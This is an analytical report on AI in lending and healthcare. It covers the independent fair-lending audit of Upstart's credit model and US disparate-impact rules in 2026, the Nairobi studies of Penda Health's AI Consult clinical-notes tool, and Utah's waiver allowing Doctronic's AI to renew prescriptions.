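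Upstart's model had been grouping colleges by the average admission-test scores of their incoming students. An applicant could therefore look like a worse risk than someone with the same job, income and payment record because their classmates had scored lower.

Before the audit began, Upstart stopped using test scores in its model and began grouping colleges by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the figures for minority-serving colleges so that their average equaled that of other colleges, because their graduates may earn less for reasons that include discrimination. For example, if graduates of minority-serving colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000, the model would treat a minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 like another college whose graduates earn $55,000, because both are 10% above their group's average.

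Upstart applied this adjustment only to colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group. The federal threshold for a Hispanic-serving college is 25% Hispanic enrollment, so the adjustment probably missed many of the colleges in the study.

On 1 December 2020 Upstart, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights law organisation, agreed to appoint Relman Colfax, a firm that specialises in civil-rights cases, as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax brought in the machine-learning company Sentrana and the statistician Bernard Siskin of BLDS. The firm took no position on the study that had started the dispute. It published reports in April 2021, November 2021, September 2022 and March 2024. The first set out the law and the background, and the others gave the methods and results.

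### Proxies and prices

With a few exceptions, ECOA bars lenders from using race, sex or another protected characteristic to score applicants. It also bars them from using a close proxy, meaning a variable that improves predictions only or mostly because it reveals the characteristic. A postcode would be a proxy if it improved predictions of default simply by showing which applicants were probably Black.

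The monitor found no sign that any variable in Upstart's model was a close proxy for race, national origin or sex. Some variables did predict whether an applicant was 62 or older, as one would expect of anything that measures length of time, but the monitor found no evidence that this was the main reason they helped predict repayment. Lenders often cap such variables to reduce the risk that they act as proxies for age, for instance by counting a 10-year-old credit account and a 40-year-old one as equally old. Upstart already did something similar and, on the monitor's advice, tightened the caps on some of its non-traditional variables.

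The monitor tested variables one at a time. This is a limitation with machine learning because the model can combine several variables that look harmless on their own into a close proxy for race, which the test would not detect. The monitor acknowledged this and concluded only that it had found no evidence of proxies.

The monitor found that Black, Hispanic and female applicants received somewhat higher interest rates, but every gap was below the threshold at which it would investigate. It measured each gap as the difference between two groups' average rates divided by the standard deviation of all rates, and set the threshold at 0.30. If rates had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, a gap of 2 points would fall below the threshold. On a $10,000 loan over five years, a borrower would pay almost $700 more at 22% than at 20%. The public reports do not give the size of Upstart's actual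 gaps, which may have been much smaller.

### A gap in approvals

A lender can treat every applicant by the same neutral rules and still refuse one group more often. US law calls this disparate impact, and it has three parts:

1. The model puts a protected group at a disadvantage.
2. The lender shows that the model serves a legitimate business need.
3. Even so, the model is unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model with a smaller gap, would also meet that need.

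The monitor measured the approval gap by dividing one group's approval rate by that of a comparison group, such as white applicants. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and the monitor investigated any ratio below 0.90. This threshold is stricter than the 0.80 that US employment regulators use as a rule of thumb. The monitor had to estimate applicants' race, and it left out American Indian and multiracial applicants because the estimates for them were too unreliable.

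The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in each of the three quarters examined, from early 2021 to early 2022. The ratio for women was below 1 in the first and last quarters but stayed above the 0.90 threshold. Hispanic applicants did slightly better than the comparison group at first and slightly worse a year later. The pool contained only people who met at least one partner bank's requirements, so the gap came mainly from Upstart's model rather than the banks' rules. Upstart kept the exact ratios confidential.

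The monitor deliberately did not adjust these ratios for income, debt or payment history. If a lender relies on income, for instance, comparing only people with equal incomes would hide any harm caused by using income. But an unadjusted gap can also reflect real differences in default risk, many of which result from past discrimination. The monitor therefore treated the gap as grounds to look for a better model, not as proof of a violation. It wrote that, in its experience with other credit models, a significant gap for at least one group is "not unusual" at this stage.

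In 2019 Upstart had reported no disparities that needed further analysis. The two results are compatible because the earlier test compared Upstart's model with the traditional one. Suppose a traditional model approves 40% of white applicants and 28% of Black applicants, and a new model approves 25% more applicants from each group, or 50% and 35%. Approvals rise for both groups, but the ratio of the Black approval rate to the white rate is still 0.70.

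### How much accuracy a fairer model may cost

Suppose a lender uses that new model, which approves 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants. Its engineers drop a few variables, retrain the model and produce an alternative that approves 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, so the ratio of approval rates is 0.80. Out of every 1,000 Black applicants, 50 more would get a loan. The alternative is slightly less accurate, and the lender has to decide whether the alternative still meets the business need.

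To measure accuracy, the lender divides its past borrowers into five groups. It trains each model on four groups and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until every group has been the test group. The figures below are invented error scores, where lower is better.

| Test group | Current model | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 977 | 7 |
| 2 | 990 | 995 | 5 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |
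| 4 | 1,010 | 1,017 | 7 |
| 5 | 1,030 | 1,036 | 6 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,006 | 6 |

The monitor would start from the spread in the current model's scores. Their standard deviation is about 22.4, and dividing it by √5 gives a standard error of 10. The model's true average error could therefore easily be anywhere between 990 and 1,010. The monitor called this range the uncertainty interval, and it has about a 68% chance of covering the true value. The alternative model's score of 1,006 falls within this interval. On this view, the lender was willing to launch a model whose error might be 1,010, so it has little reason to reject another for scoring 1,006.

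Upstart would look at the last column. Some groups of borrowers are harder for both models to predict, but testing the models on the same people removes that source of noise. The alternative does worse in every group, by an average of 6 points with a standard error of about 0.4. It is almost certainly less accurate, so the lender may reject it.

Upstart's method is statistically better for finding out which model is more accurate. The monitor was asking whether the difference is large enough to matter, which is closer to the legal question, since the commentary on the federal rule then referred to a need that another method could "reasonably" meet as well. But the monitor's interval is an odd measure of whether a difference matters, because it shrinks as the lender runs more tests. The monitor estimated that using 15 test groups instead of five would have cut Upstart's interval from 10 points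 to about 5, with no change to the model or the business.

Upstart's method also has a problem. Developers train the current model to minimize this particular error, so almost any alternative will score slightly worse. With enough data, Upstart's test would reject a much fairer model over a trivial loss of accuracy. Yet Upstart usually updates its own model only if the error improves by at least one point, so it already ignores smaller differences. The disagreement is about how large a loss of accuracy must be to matter.

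### Two alternatives to Upstart's model

Relman Colfax's third report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), describes the monitor's search. The monitor tried many combinations of Upstart's variables and changed the settings that control how the model learns. Most candidate models lost too much accuracy or did not narrow the gap, and the monitor examined two closely.

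| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | higher | higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Their annual return | −0.45 points | −1.27 points |

Model 2 passed the monitor's test, even with the narrower 5-point interval. Model 4 failed, and the monitor would not have recommended it.

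Two further checks supported Model 2. It identified likely defaulters as well as the current model did, so it did not seem to approve more people who would default. Its extra error probably came from predicting early repayment, which affects investors' profits but does not harm borrowers. The monitor also trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative was 8.9 points worse than the simplified model. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse and did better in two of five subgroups. This suggests that small differences in testing may not last once a model is in use. The evidence is weak because it covers loans from a single quarter, and the monitor had used later data to choose which variables the alternative would drop.

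The profit figures are the best evidence for Upstart. A 3.6% fall in expected profit matters to an investor who can put the money elsewhere. Upstart would earn more in fees because more people would accept loans, but it depends on the banks and investors whose expected profit would fall. The monitor accepted that a court might take these figures as evidence against Model 2. It also pointed out that the figures are based on the assumption that the current model's predictions are exactly right, although all three models had predicted too many defaults in an earlier set of loans.

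Upstart had repayment data only for people whom earlier versions of its model had approved, so the data could not show whether the model had wrongly refused a group of good borrowers. A lender can fill this gap by approving some applicants at random, as Branch does in Nigeria, but it loses money on those who default.

### The impasse

Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished, which made Model 2 obsolete. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart use the same method for every future update and adopt any fairer model that passed.

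Upstart accepted most of the monitor's recommendations. It now tests for disparate impact before each update, uses the 0.90 threshold and searches for alternatives whenever it finds a significant gap. But it declined to use the uncertainty interval, arguing that the interval was statistically unsound and would make its models unacceptably inaccurate. It said that a company selling accurate predictions to investors cannot tolerate losses of accuracy that an ordinary bank might accept. The monitor replied that if an alternative has to match the current model exactly, a lender will "rarely if ever" adopt one, and the testing risks becoming "window-dressing". It added that some lenders accept a larger loss of accuracy than it was proposing. It also conceded that a court might side with Upstart, since no court had decided a directly comparable case.

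Upstart said its own approach could still bring substantial improvement. It had developed a technique called adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects disparities in the first and feeds them back into training to reduce them. The monitor did not verify the results. Citing cost, Upstart planned to use the technique for approval gaps only when the ratio fell below 0.80, and to use a more traditional search when it was between 0.80 and 0.90.

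The company also proposed lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, whom it would identify partly by neighbourhood. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to help design the scheme but gave no view on its merits. When the audit ended in March 2024, the two sides had still not agreed on how much accuracy a lender must give up.

The audit therefore leaves the inclusion claim partly intact. Upstart's model may well approve more people of every race than a traditional model would, since nothing in the four reports contradicts this. But the monitor did not test that comparison or follow borrowers to see whether the loans helped them. It also excluded marketing, so it could not tell whether Upstart's advertising reached some groups less than others. It did show that Upstart could probably have approved more Black applicants at a modest cost, which the 2019 comparison with a weaker model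 could not reveal.

### US rules in late 2026

The monitor, Upstart and the advocacy groups all asked regulators for guidance on how to search for fairer models. Ficklin, the CFPB official who had co-written the 2019 post, said in 2023 that rigorous searches were a critical part of complying with the law. The CFPB reversed its position in April 2026 with *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule under which ECOA prohibits intentional discrimination but not disparate impact. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

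The CFPB's main argument is that ECOA lacks the wording that led the Supreme Court to allow disparate-impact claims under housing and employment laws. Those laws refer to the effects of an action, while ECOA only prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. Since 1977, regulators had relied on congressional reports, one of which said that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices, but the CFPB now considers such reports insufficient. Opponents replied that the Supreme Court has also accepted disparate-impact claims under a housing provision that doesn't mention effects, and that the one federal appeals court to decide the question directly for ECOA had allowed them.

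The agency also worried that the old rule discouraged innovation and pushed lenders to consider race to avoid liability. Critics said the agency had given no examples. Upstart's adjustment for minority-serving colleges might be an example of considering race, since it treats colleges differently according to their students' race, although it does not use the applicant's race. As for innovation, Upstart built and repeatedly updated its model while the old rule was in force, with a no-action letter for part of that time.

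Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change, and many commenters argued that intent is hard to prove when a complex model makes the decision. The CFPB answered that "policy cannot override the law". A lender that deliberately uses a proxy for race still breaks the law, but under the new rule ECOA no longer requires a lender like Upstart to look for a fairer model. The rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*.

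The 2026 rule also reduces the need for no-action letters, because it removes the disparate-impact risk under ECOA for every lender and requires no data in return. Upstart's letter protected one company in exchange for data. Upstart's 2019 figures would probably not have satisfied the CFPB's short-lived 2025 policy on such letters, because they show increased access but do not prove an untapped need.

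Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as other federal agencies had. But the Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in mortgages, and so do some state laws.

Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington in May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). One plaintiff is BLDS, the firm of the statistician who worked on the Upstart audit. *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) shows that the plaintiffs include companies that sell tests for bias in credit models. These companies have expertise, but also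 a commercial interest in the old rule. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. The plaintiffs are represented by the National Consumer Law Center and the Legal Defense Fund, which had signed the Upstart agreement.

States are becoming more important as federal agencies withdraw. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and mortgage lenders have sued to block it, arguing that it forces them to make race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company that used automated underwriting. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had disadvantaged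 Black and Hispanic applicants by scoring applicants partly on the average loan default rate at their college. No court ruled on the allegations, but the case shows that a lender's use of school data can still lead to state enforcement.

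## An AI assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

As with AI lending, the claim for AI tools for health workers is that a system that does its task well also leaves people better off. AI Consult, which checks clinicians' notes, is one of the few that have been tested both on how well they do their task and on whether patients are better off. Penda Health, which has 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, built it on a language model from OpenAI. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) reported in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. A randomized trial published a year later also found better notes, but no clear difference in how patients fared.

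The claim that AI benefits the underserved is about the quality of care here, rather than access to it, because the patients can already reach a clinic. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Because of this shortage, clinical officers, who train for three years and often have no senior colleague to consult, provide much of Kenya's primary care. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the report of the trial, that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. Penda's clinics mostly serve low- and middle-income neighbourhoods, and insurance covered just over half of the visits in the first study.

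### How the tool works

Suppose a clinical officer is treating a feverish child. She types the complaint, her findings, the tests she wants, a diagnosis and a prescription into Penda's electronic record. Each time she leaves one of these fields, the system sends what she has written to OpenAI's GPT-4o, without the child's name. The system adds instructions that describe the clinic, summarise treatment guidelines and give examples of minor and serious problems. Within about three seconds the model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

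Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert, for example about an antibiotic that a child does not need, opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing. She can still leave the prescription as it is. If she changes it, the model checks the new version.

The model has access only to what is in the record, but it can prompt the officer to look for more. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

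An earlier version, introduced in February 2024, ran only when the officer clicked a button. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 cases from later that year and found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), most often an unsuitable drug. At that rate, a random sample of 100 cases would contain no harmful advice only about three times in 10,000, so the two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards. Officers followed the harmful advice at least partly in 67 cases, but follow-up found no patient harmed by it. The tool's advice removed or reduced a risk in 118 cases. Officers changed nothing in 62% of cases.

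### The first study

Penda then rebuilt the tool to run automatically and studied it together with OpenAI, which paid for the research. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. In all, 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not.

To count errors, the researchers drew a random sample of 5,666 visits and asked 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the notes from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error. OpenAI chose the physicians, but they did not know which clinicians had the tool. The table gives the results from 1 March onwards. Its error rates are calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

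| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 7% to 18% |

These are sizeable gains, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the clinicians with the tool were better to begin with. But the physicians saw only the notes, and the tool also made clinicians write more. By the end, a typical note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it. If an officer tells a mother to come back should the fever persist but doesn't write it down, a reviewer will count the missing follow-up plan as a fault. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care.

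The ratings were also noisy, since two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance. Korom and colleagues also had two of OpenAI's language models rate the notes, and the models' ratings showed larger reductions in treatment errors, 19% and 22%. The researchers acknowledge that this may be because a language model had already checked the notes.

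The 13% reduction in treatment errors is also the combined effect of the tool and coaching. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, with an interval from −3% to 11%, and clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians who had the tool, but stayed at about 40% among the others, for whom the model ran without showing its alerts. Penda had also made the tool faster by then, so coaching may not explain the whole change.

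Patients' own reports showed little difference. When Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the rest. That gap could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. The follow-up seems to have measured satisfaction as well as health. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicines they wanted.

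The paper discusses these results and calls for larger studies of patient outcomes, but its abstract leaves the results out. The abstract projects that the tool would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda. It also reports that every clinician surveyed thought the tool improved their care, but doesn't mention that only 36 of the 57 replied. The reported total of 39,849 visits is about seven times the number that physicians rated, although the study's two groups add up to 39,579.

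### A trial that followed patients

The randomized trial began four days after the first study ended. Researchers from the KEMRI-Wellcome Trust programme in Kenya and the University of Birmingham led it, and the Gates Foundation funded it. The trial was more independent than the first study, but not completely. Two of its 15 authors hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and advice during the tool's development.

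The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. Their assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each was in, and lost track of only 90.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

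Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The raw odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were about 8% higher with the tool. After adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, the researchers estimated that the odds were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

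Adjustment usually changes little in a randomized trial, because random assignment makes the groups similar, but here it reversed the result. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain why, but the likely cause is that the two groups' patients were spread very unevenly over the clinics. Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group. Pipeline supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the other. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it.

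An invented trial with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | Without AI: patients | Without AI: failures | With AI: patients | With AI: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 3,000 | 30 (1.0%) | 2,000 | 16 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 1,000 | 50 (5.0%) | 2,000 | 80 (4.0%) |
| Both clinics | 4,000 | 80 (2.0%) | 4,000 | 96 (2.4%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic, yet the AI group does worse overall, because half of its patients come from clinic B, where people are sicker. Comparing patients within the same clinic recovers the benefit. (Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.)

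The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is still fragile. It comes from only 196 failures among the patients of 103 officers in 16 clinics, and such a large correction depends heavily on the statistical model. The interval also includes 1, so the data are consistent with no effect. Michigan Public described the result as a 23% fall in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That description alone would not tell a listener that treatment had failed for more patients in the AI group.

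The trial paper concludes that any benefit is "probably modest", estimating that the tool leads to between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. That is modest in absolute terms, but the baseline was only about 20 failures per 1,000, so 13 fewer would be a fall of nearly two-thirds. The trial has therefore not ruled out a large relative benefit.

The evidence on safety is limited in the same way. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group went to hospital or died, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. The authors warn that the trial was too small to detect rare harms, although they call the assistance "safe" in their abstract.

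### Better notes, similar prescriptions

The panel also graded the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for completeness, all statistically strong results. But the researchers found little difference in the specific decisions that a better treatment plan ought to change.

| Decision | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
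|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever who got antibiotics | 79% | 76% |
| Patients with a fever whose antibiotic treatment was correct, including getting none | 46% | 42% |
| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Of those, share who started treatment | 24% | 17% |
| Children assessed for malnutrition who were diagnosed with it | 36% | 38% |

The researchers found no significant difference on any of these outcomes. Some groups were small, with only 315 feverish patients in all, so the study could have missed a moderate improvement in prescribing. Still, the contrast with the panel's grades again suggests that the tool improves notes more than it improves treatment.

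Running the model cost $0.04 per patient. An unplanned analysis found that antibiotic spending was $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group (95% interval $0.04 to $0.25), which would more than cover that cost. But the $0.04 covers only use of the model, not the software around it or any coaching. The tool may also take up clinicians' time. In the first study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, but in the trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

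The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the officer's response was justified only 28% of the time.

Officers therefore left a lot of good advice unused. Nobody rewarded them for using it during the trial, whereas Penda had coached clinicians intensively in the first study. GPT-4o is now old, and a newer model would probably give better advice, but better advice alone would not make officers act on it.

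### How many patients a trial would need

The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. They partly attribute the imprecise result to a lower failure rate than expected, but the rate without the tool was 2.0%, as planned. The halving was the optimistic assumption. Treatment errors fell by 13% in the first study, and the same proportional fall in failures would lower the rate from 2.0% to about 1.7%. Some patients get worse however good their care is, so a fall to 1.8% is a more reasonable hope.

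The standard formula for the number of patients in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval, and the 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%. With rates of 0.020 and 0.018, the first term is 7.84, the second is 0.0373 and the divisor is 0.000004. The answer is about 73,000 patients per group.

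Like trials that assign whole schools, this trial needed a larger sample because it assigned officers rather than patients. Researchers multiply the sample size n by a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per officer and ρ measures how alike those patients are. The trial's planners assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per officer.

| Fall in treatment failures | Patients per group before clustering | With a design effect of 1.5 |
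|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% (the trial's plan) | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.55% (the trial's adjusted estimate) | 13,300 | 20,000 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 110,000 |

By this calculation, the actual trial had only about a 9% chance of detecting a fall to 1.8%. If the adjusted estimate is right, a trial of about 40,000 patients, roughly four times as many as took part, would probably give a clear answer.

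The paper puts the number needed at more than 100,000, and its co-author Bilal Mateen gave the estimate of 139,000 quoted earlier. Both are similar in size to the total of 146,000 for two groups of 73,000. The match is partly a coincidence, because the paper's figure is for modest differences in rarer events, such as hospital admissions and deaths.

Penda could not run such a trial alone. At 90 patients per officer, each group of 110,000 patients would need about 1,200 officers. Having the same officers treat more people would not solve the problem because, on the planners' assumptions, 51 officers cannot provide more information than about 9,000 unrelated patients would, however many people they see. The researchers and their partners decided not to extend the trial.

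### Do better notes lead to better health?

In the University of Birmingham press release *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston argues that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up on their own, so even much better clinical reasoning would change outcomes only slightly, and the change would be hard to measure. Fourteen days is also too short to see the benefit of controlling someone's blood pressure. On this view, small improvements in care add up over hundreds of thousands of visits, and at four cents a patient, even a small gain could be good value. If the tool really prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, which is the trial's adjusted estimate, running the AI model costs about $8 for each failure prevented.

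The trial may also have understated the effect. Officers with and without the tool worked in the same clinics and could learn from each other. Some of those without it had probably used it a few weeks earlier in the first study, which found signs that clinicians learned to avoid mistakes before an alert appeared. Penda was also already well run, with regular audits, and its older rule-based reminders and other quality work had raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%.

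The other reading is that the benefit to patients is unproven and better notes are weak evidence for it. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study in Kano, Nigeria, supports this view. Community health workers at two clinics examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician next examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. The researchers randomized the order of the two plans rather than the patients, and because of a software error the order was properly random only for the last 491 patients. Nobody was treated on the basis of the AI's advice, so the study has no patient outcomes.

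The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and, in 95% of cases, said the advice helped them provide better care. The physicians who had examined the patients disagreed. The researchers also had academic physicians read the notes for 59 of the patients, and the table compares the two sets of judgments. The intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Who judged the plans | Patients | Plans with an error before AI advice | Change after AI advice (percentage points) | 95% interval |
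|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians who examined the patient | 450 | 64% | −0.9 | −4.0 to 2.2 |
| The same physicians, selected patients | 59 | 93% | −3.6 | −13.0 to 5.8 |
| Academic physicians who read the notes | 59 | 63% | −15.8 | −24.4 to −7.2 |

The academic physicians saw a large improvement where the treating physicians saw little or none. Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more care. The academic physicians had more training and may have judged the long-term benefit better, but the treating physicians had met the patients and may have known that more aggressive treatment would not work for them. The 59 cases were also atypical, because the researchers chose patients whose plans the treating physician had rated as especially harmful or as much changed by the advice.

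Laboratory tests provided a third measure. After seeing the AI's advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative but more negative tests for urinary infections and anaemia, and they did not find significantly more cases of any of the three. Abaluck and colleagues also found that the model's recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought them closer to the physician's plan. This casts doubt on the common claim that a human in the loop will filter out bad advice.

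The Kano tool was a prototype used by less specialised staff, so its results do not transfer directly to AI Consult. The warning about method still applies, because both Nairobi studies measured the quality of care largely by asking physicians to read notes.

### Beyond well-run city clinics

The Nairobi trial did not measure access to care. All its patients had already reached a clinic, and it did not test whether the tool lets officers see more patients or lets less-trained staff safely treat people who would otherwise get no care. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who was not involved in the trial, told Michigan Public that AI may matter most for access, for example by drafting notes to save time or talking to patients directly.

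All the clinics were urban and private and belonged to one company that had used electronic records since 2017. The tool might help rural public clinics more, because their care has more room to improve, or less, because it needs an electronic record, a reliable connection and perhaps someone to coach the staff.

A trial in China did include rural people. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,113 people in 11 provinces to a consultation with or without preparatory lessons through a chatbot. Those who had the lessons scored 2.95 on a measure of health awareness, against 2.34 for the others, a large difference of about half a standard deviation. But the trial measured awareness rather than health, and because every participant had a consultation, it cannot show what a chatbot does for people who have no care at all.

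Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, so the trial needed neither a waiver nor the board's permission. A clinician also makes every decision, unlike under Utah's waiver for AI prescription renewals. Still, Nicholas Okumu, an orthopaedic surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, called for caution in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (2026), noting that two studies of the tool had given different results.

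In January 2026, five months before the trial's results appeared, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced $50 million for AI in 1,000 clinics, starting in Rwanda, according to The Borgen Project, an anti-poverty organisation. In February the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the Novo Nordisk Foundation committed $60 million to research on health AI in low- and middle-income countries.

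## Utah's waiver for AI prescription renewals

AI Consult only advises clinicians, but Doctronic, a US company with an AI health assistant, wanted its system to renew prescriptions itself, which Utah law reserves for licensed practitioners. In October 2025 the state agreed to waive the relevant rules for a year. The Utah Department of Commerce's announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), described a test of whether AI can "help close gaps in access" and keep people from running out of medicine.

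### How the waiver works

Utah's 2024 AI law created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule also signs the agreement. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main reason for these agreements is to gather evidence from pilots about whether a rule needs updating. The office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason.

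The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is titled a draft but was signed by all the parties, sets the terms for Doctronic. The state's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for renewing prescriptions without a licence, or discipline the doctor whose name goes on a renewal merely for relying on the system. Unlike other telehealth providers, Doctronic doesn't have to keep a medical record for each patient and make it available to them. Privacy law and federal law still apply, and patients can still sue.

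Suppose a woman in rural Utah has no refills left for lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. She creates an account with Doctronic, proves her identity through an outside service and photographs the bottle. Doctronic checks the label against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and passes the case to a doctor if the dose has changed. Its system then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. If her answers fit the guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy. Otherwise a doctor decides, and she can ask for a doctor at any point. She pays $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article from the law firm Dinsmore. The system cannot prescribe a new medicine or change a dose, and after a limited number of renewals she has to see a clinician.

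The list began with 192 medicines. It includes blood thinners, antidepressants and drugs for heart failure, as well as many over-the-counter products such as melatonin and vitamin D. It excludes controlled substances such as opioids.

Doctors check less as the pilot proceeds.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
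| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The state later tightened the first step. Doctors must now check 250 renewals in each group of medicines, and the AI office must give its approval, before that group can move to the next step. Otherwise, errors with blood thinners could have gone unnoticed among 250 renewals for allergy pills.

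Even so, 250 cases is a small sample for finding rare errors. If doctors find no dangerous renewal among *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, by a standard rule of thumb for a 95% interval. That is 1.2% for 250 cases, and 0.24% after another 1,000 cases without one. The agreement also names measures for judging the system, such as how often doctors agree with it, but sets no score it must reach.

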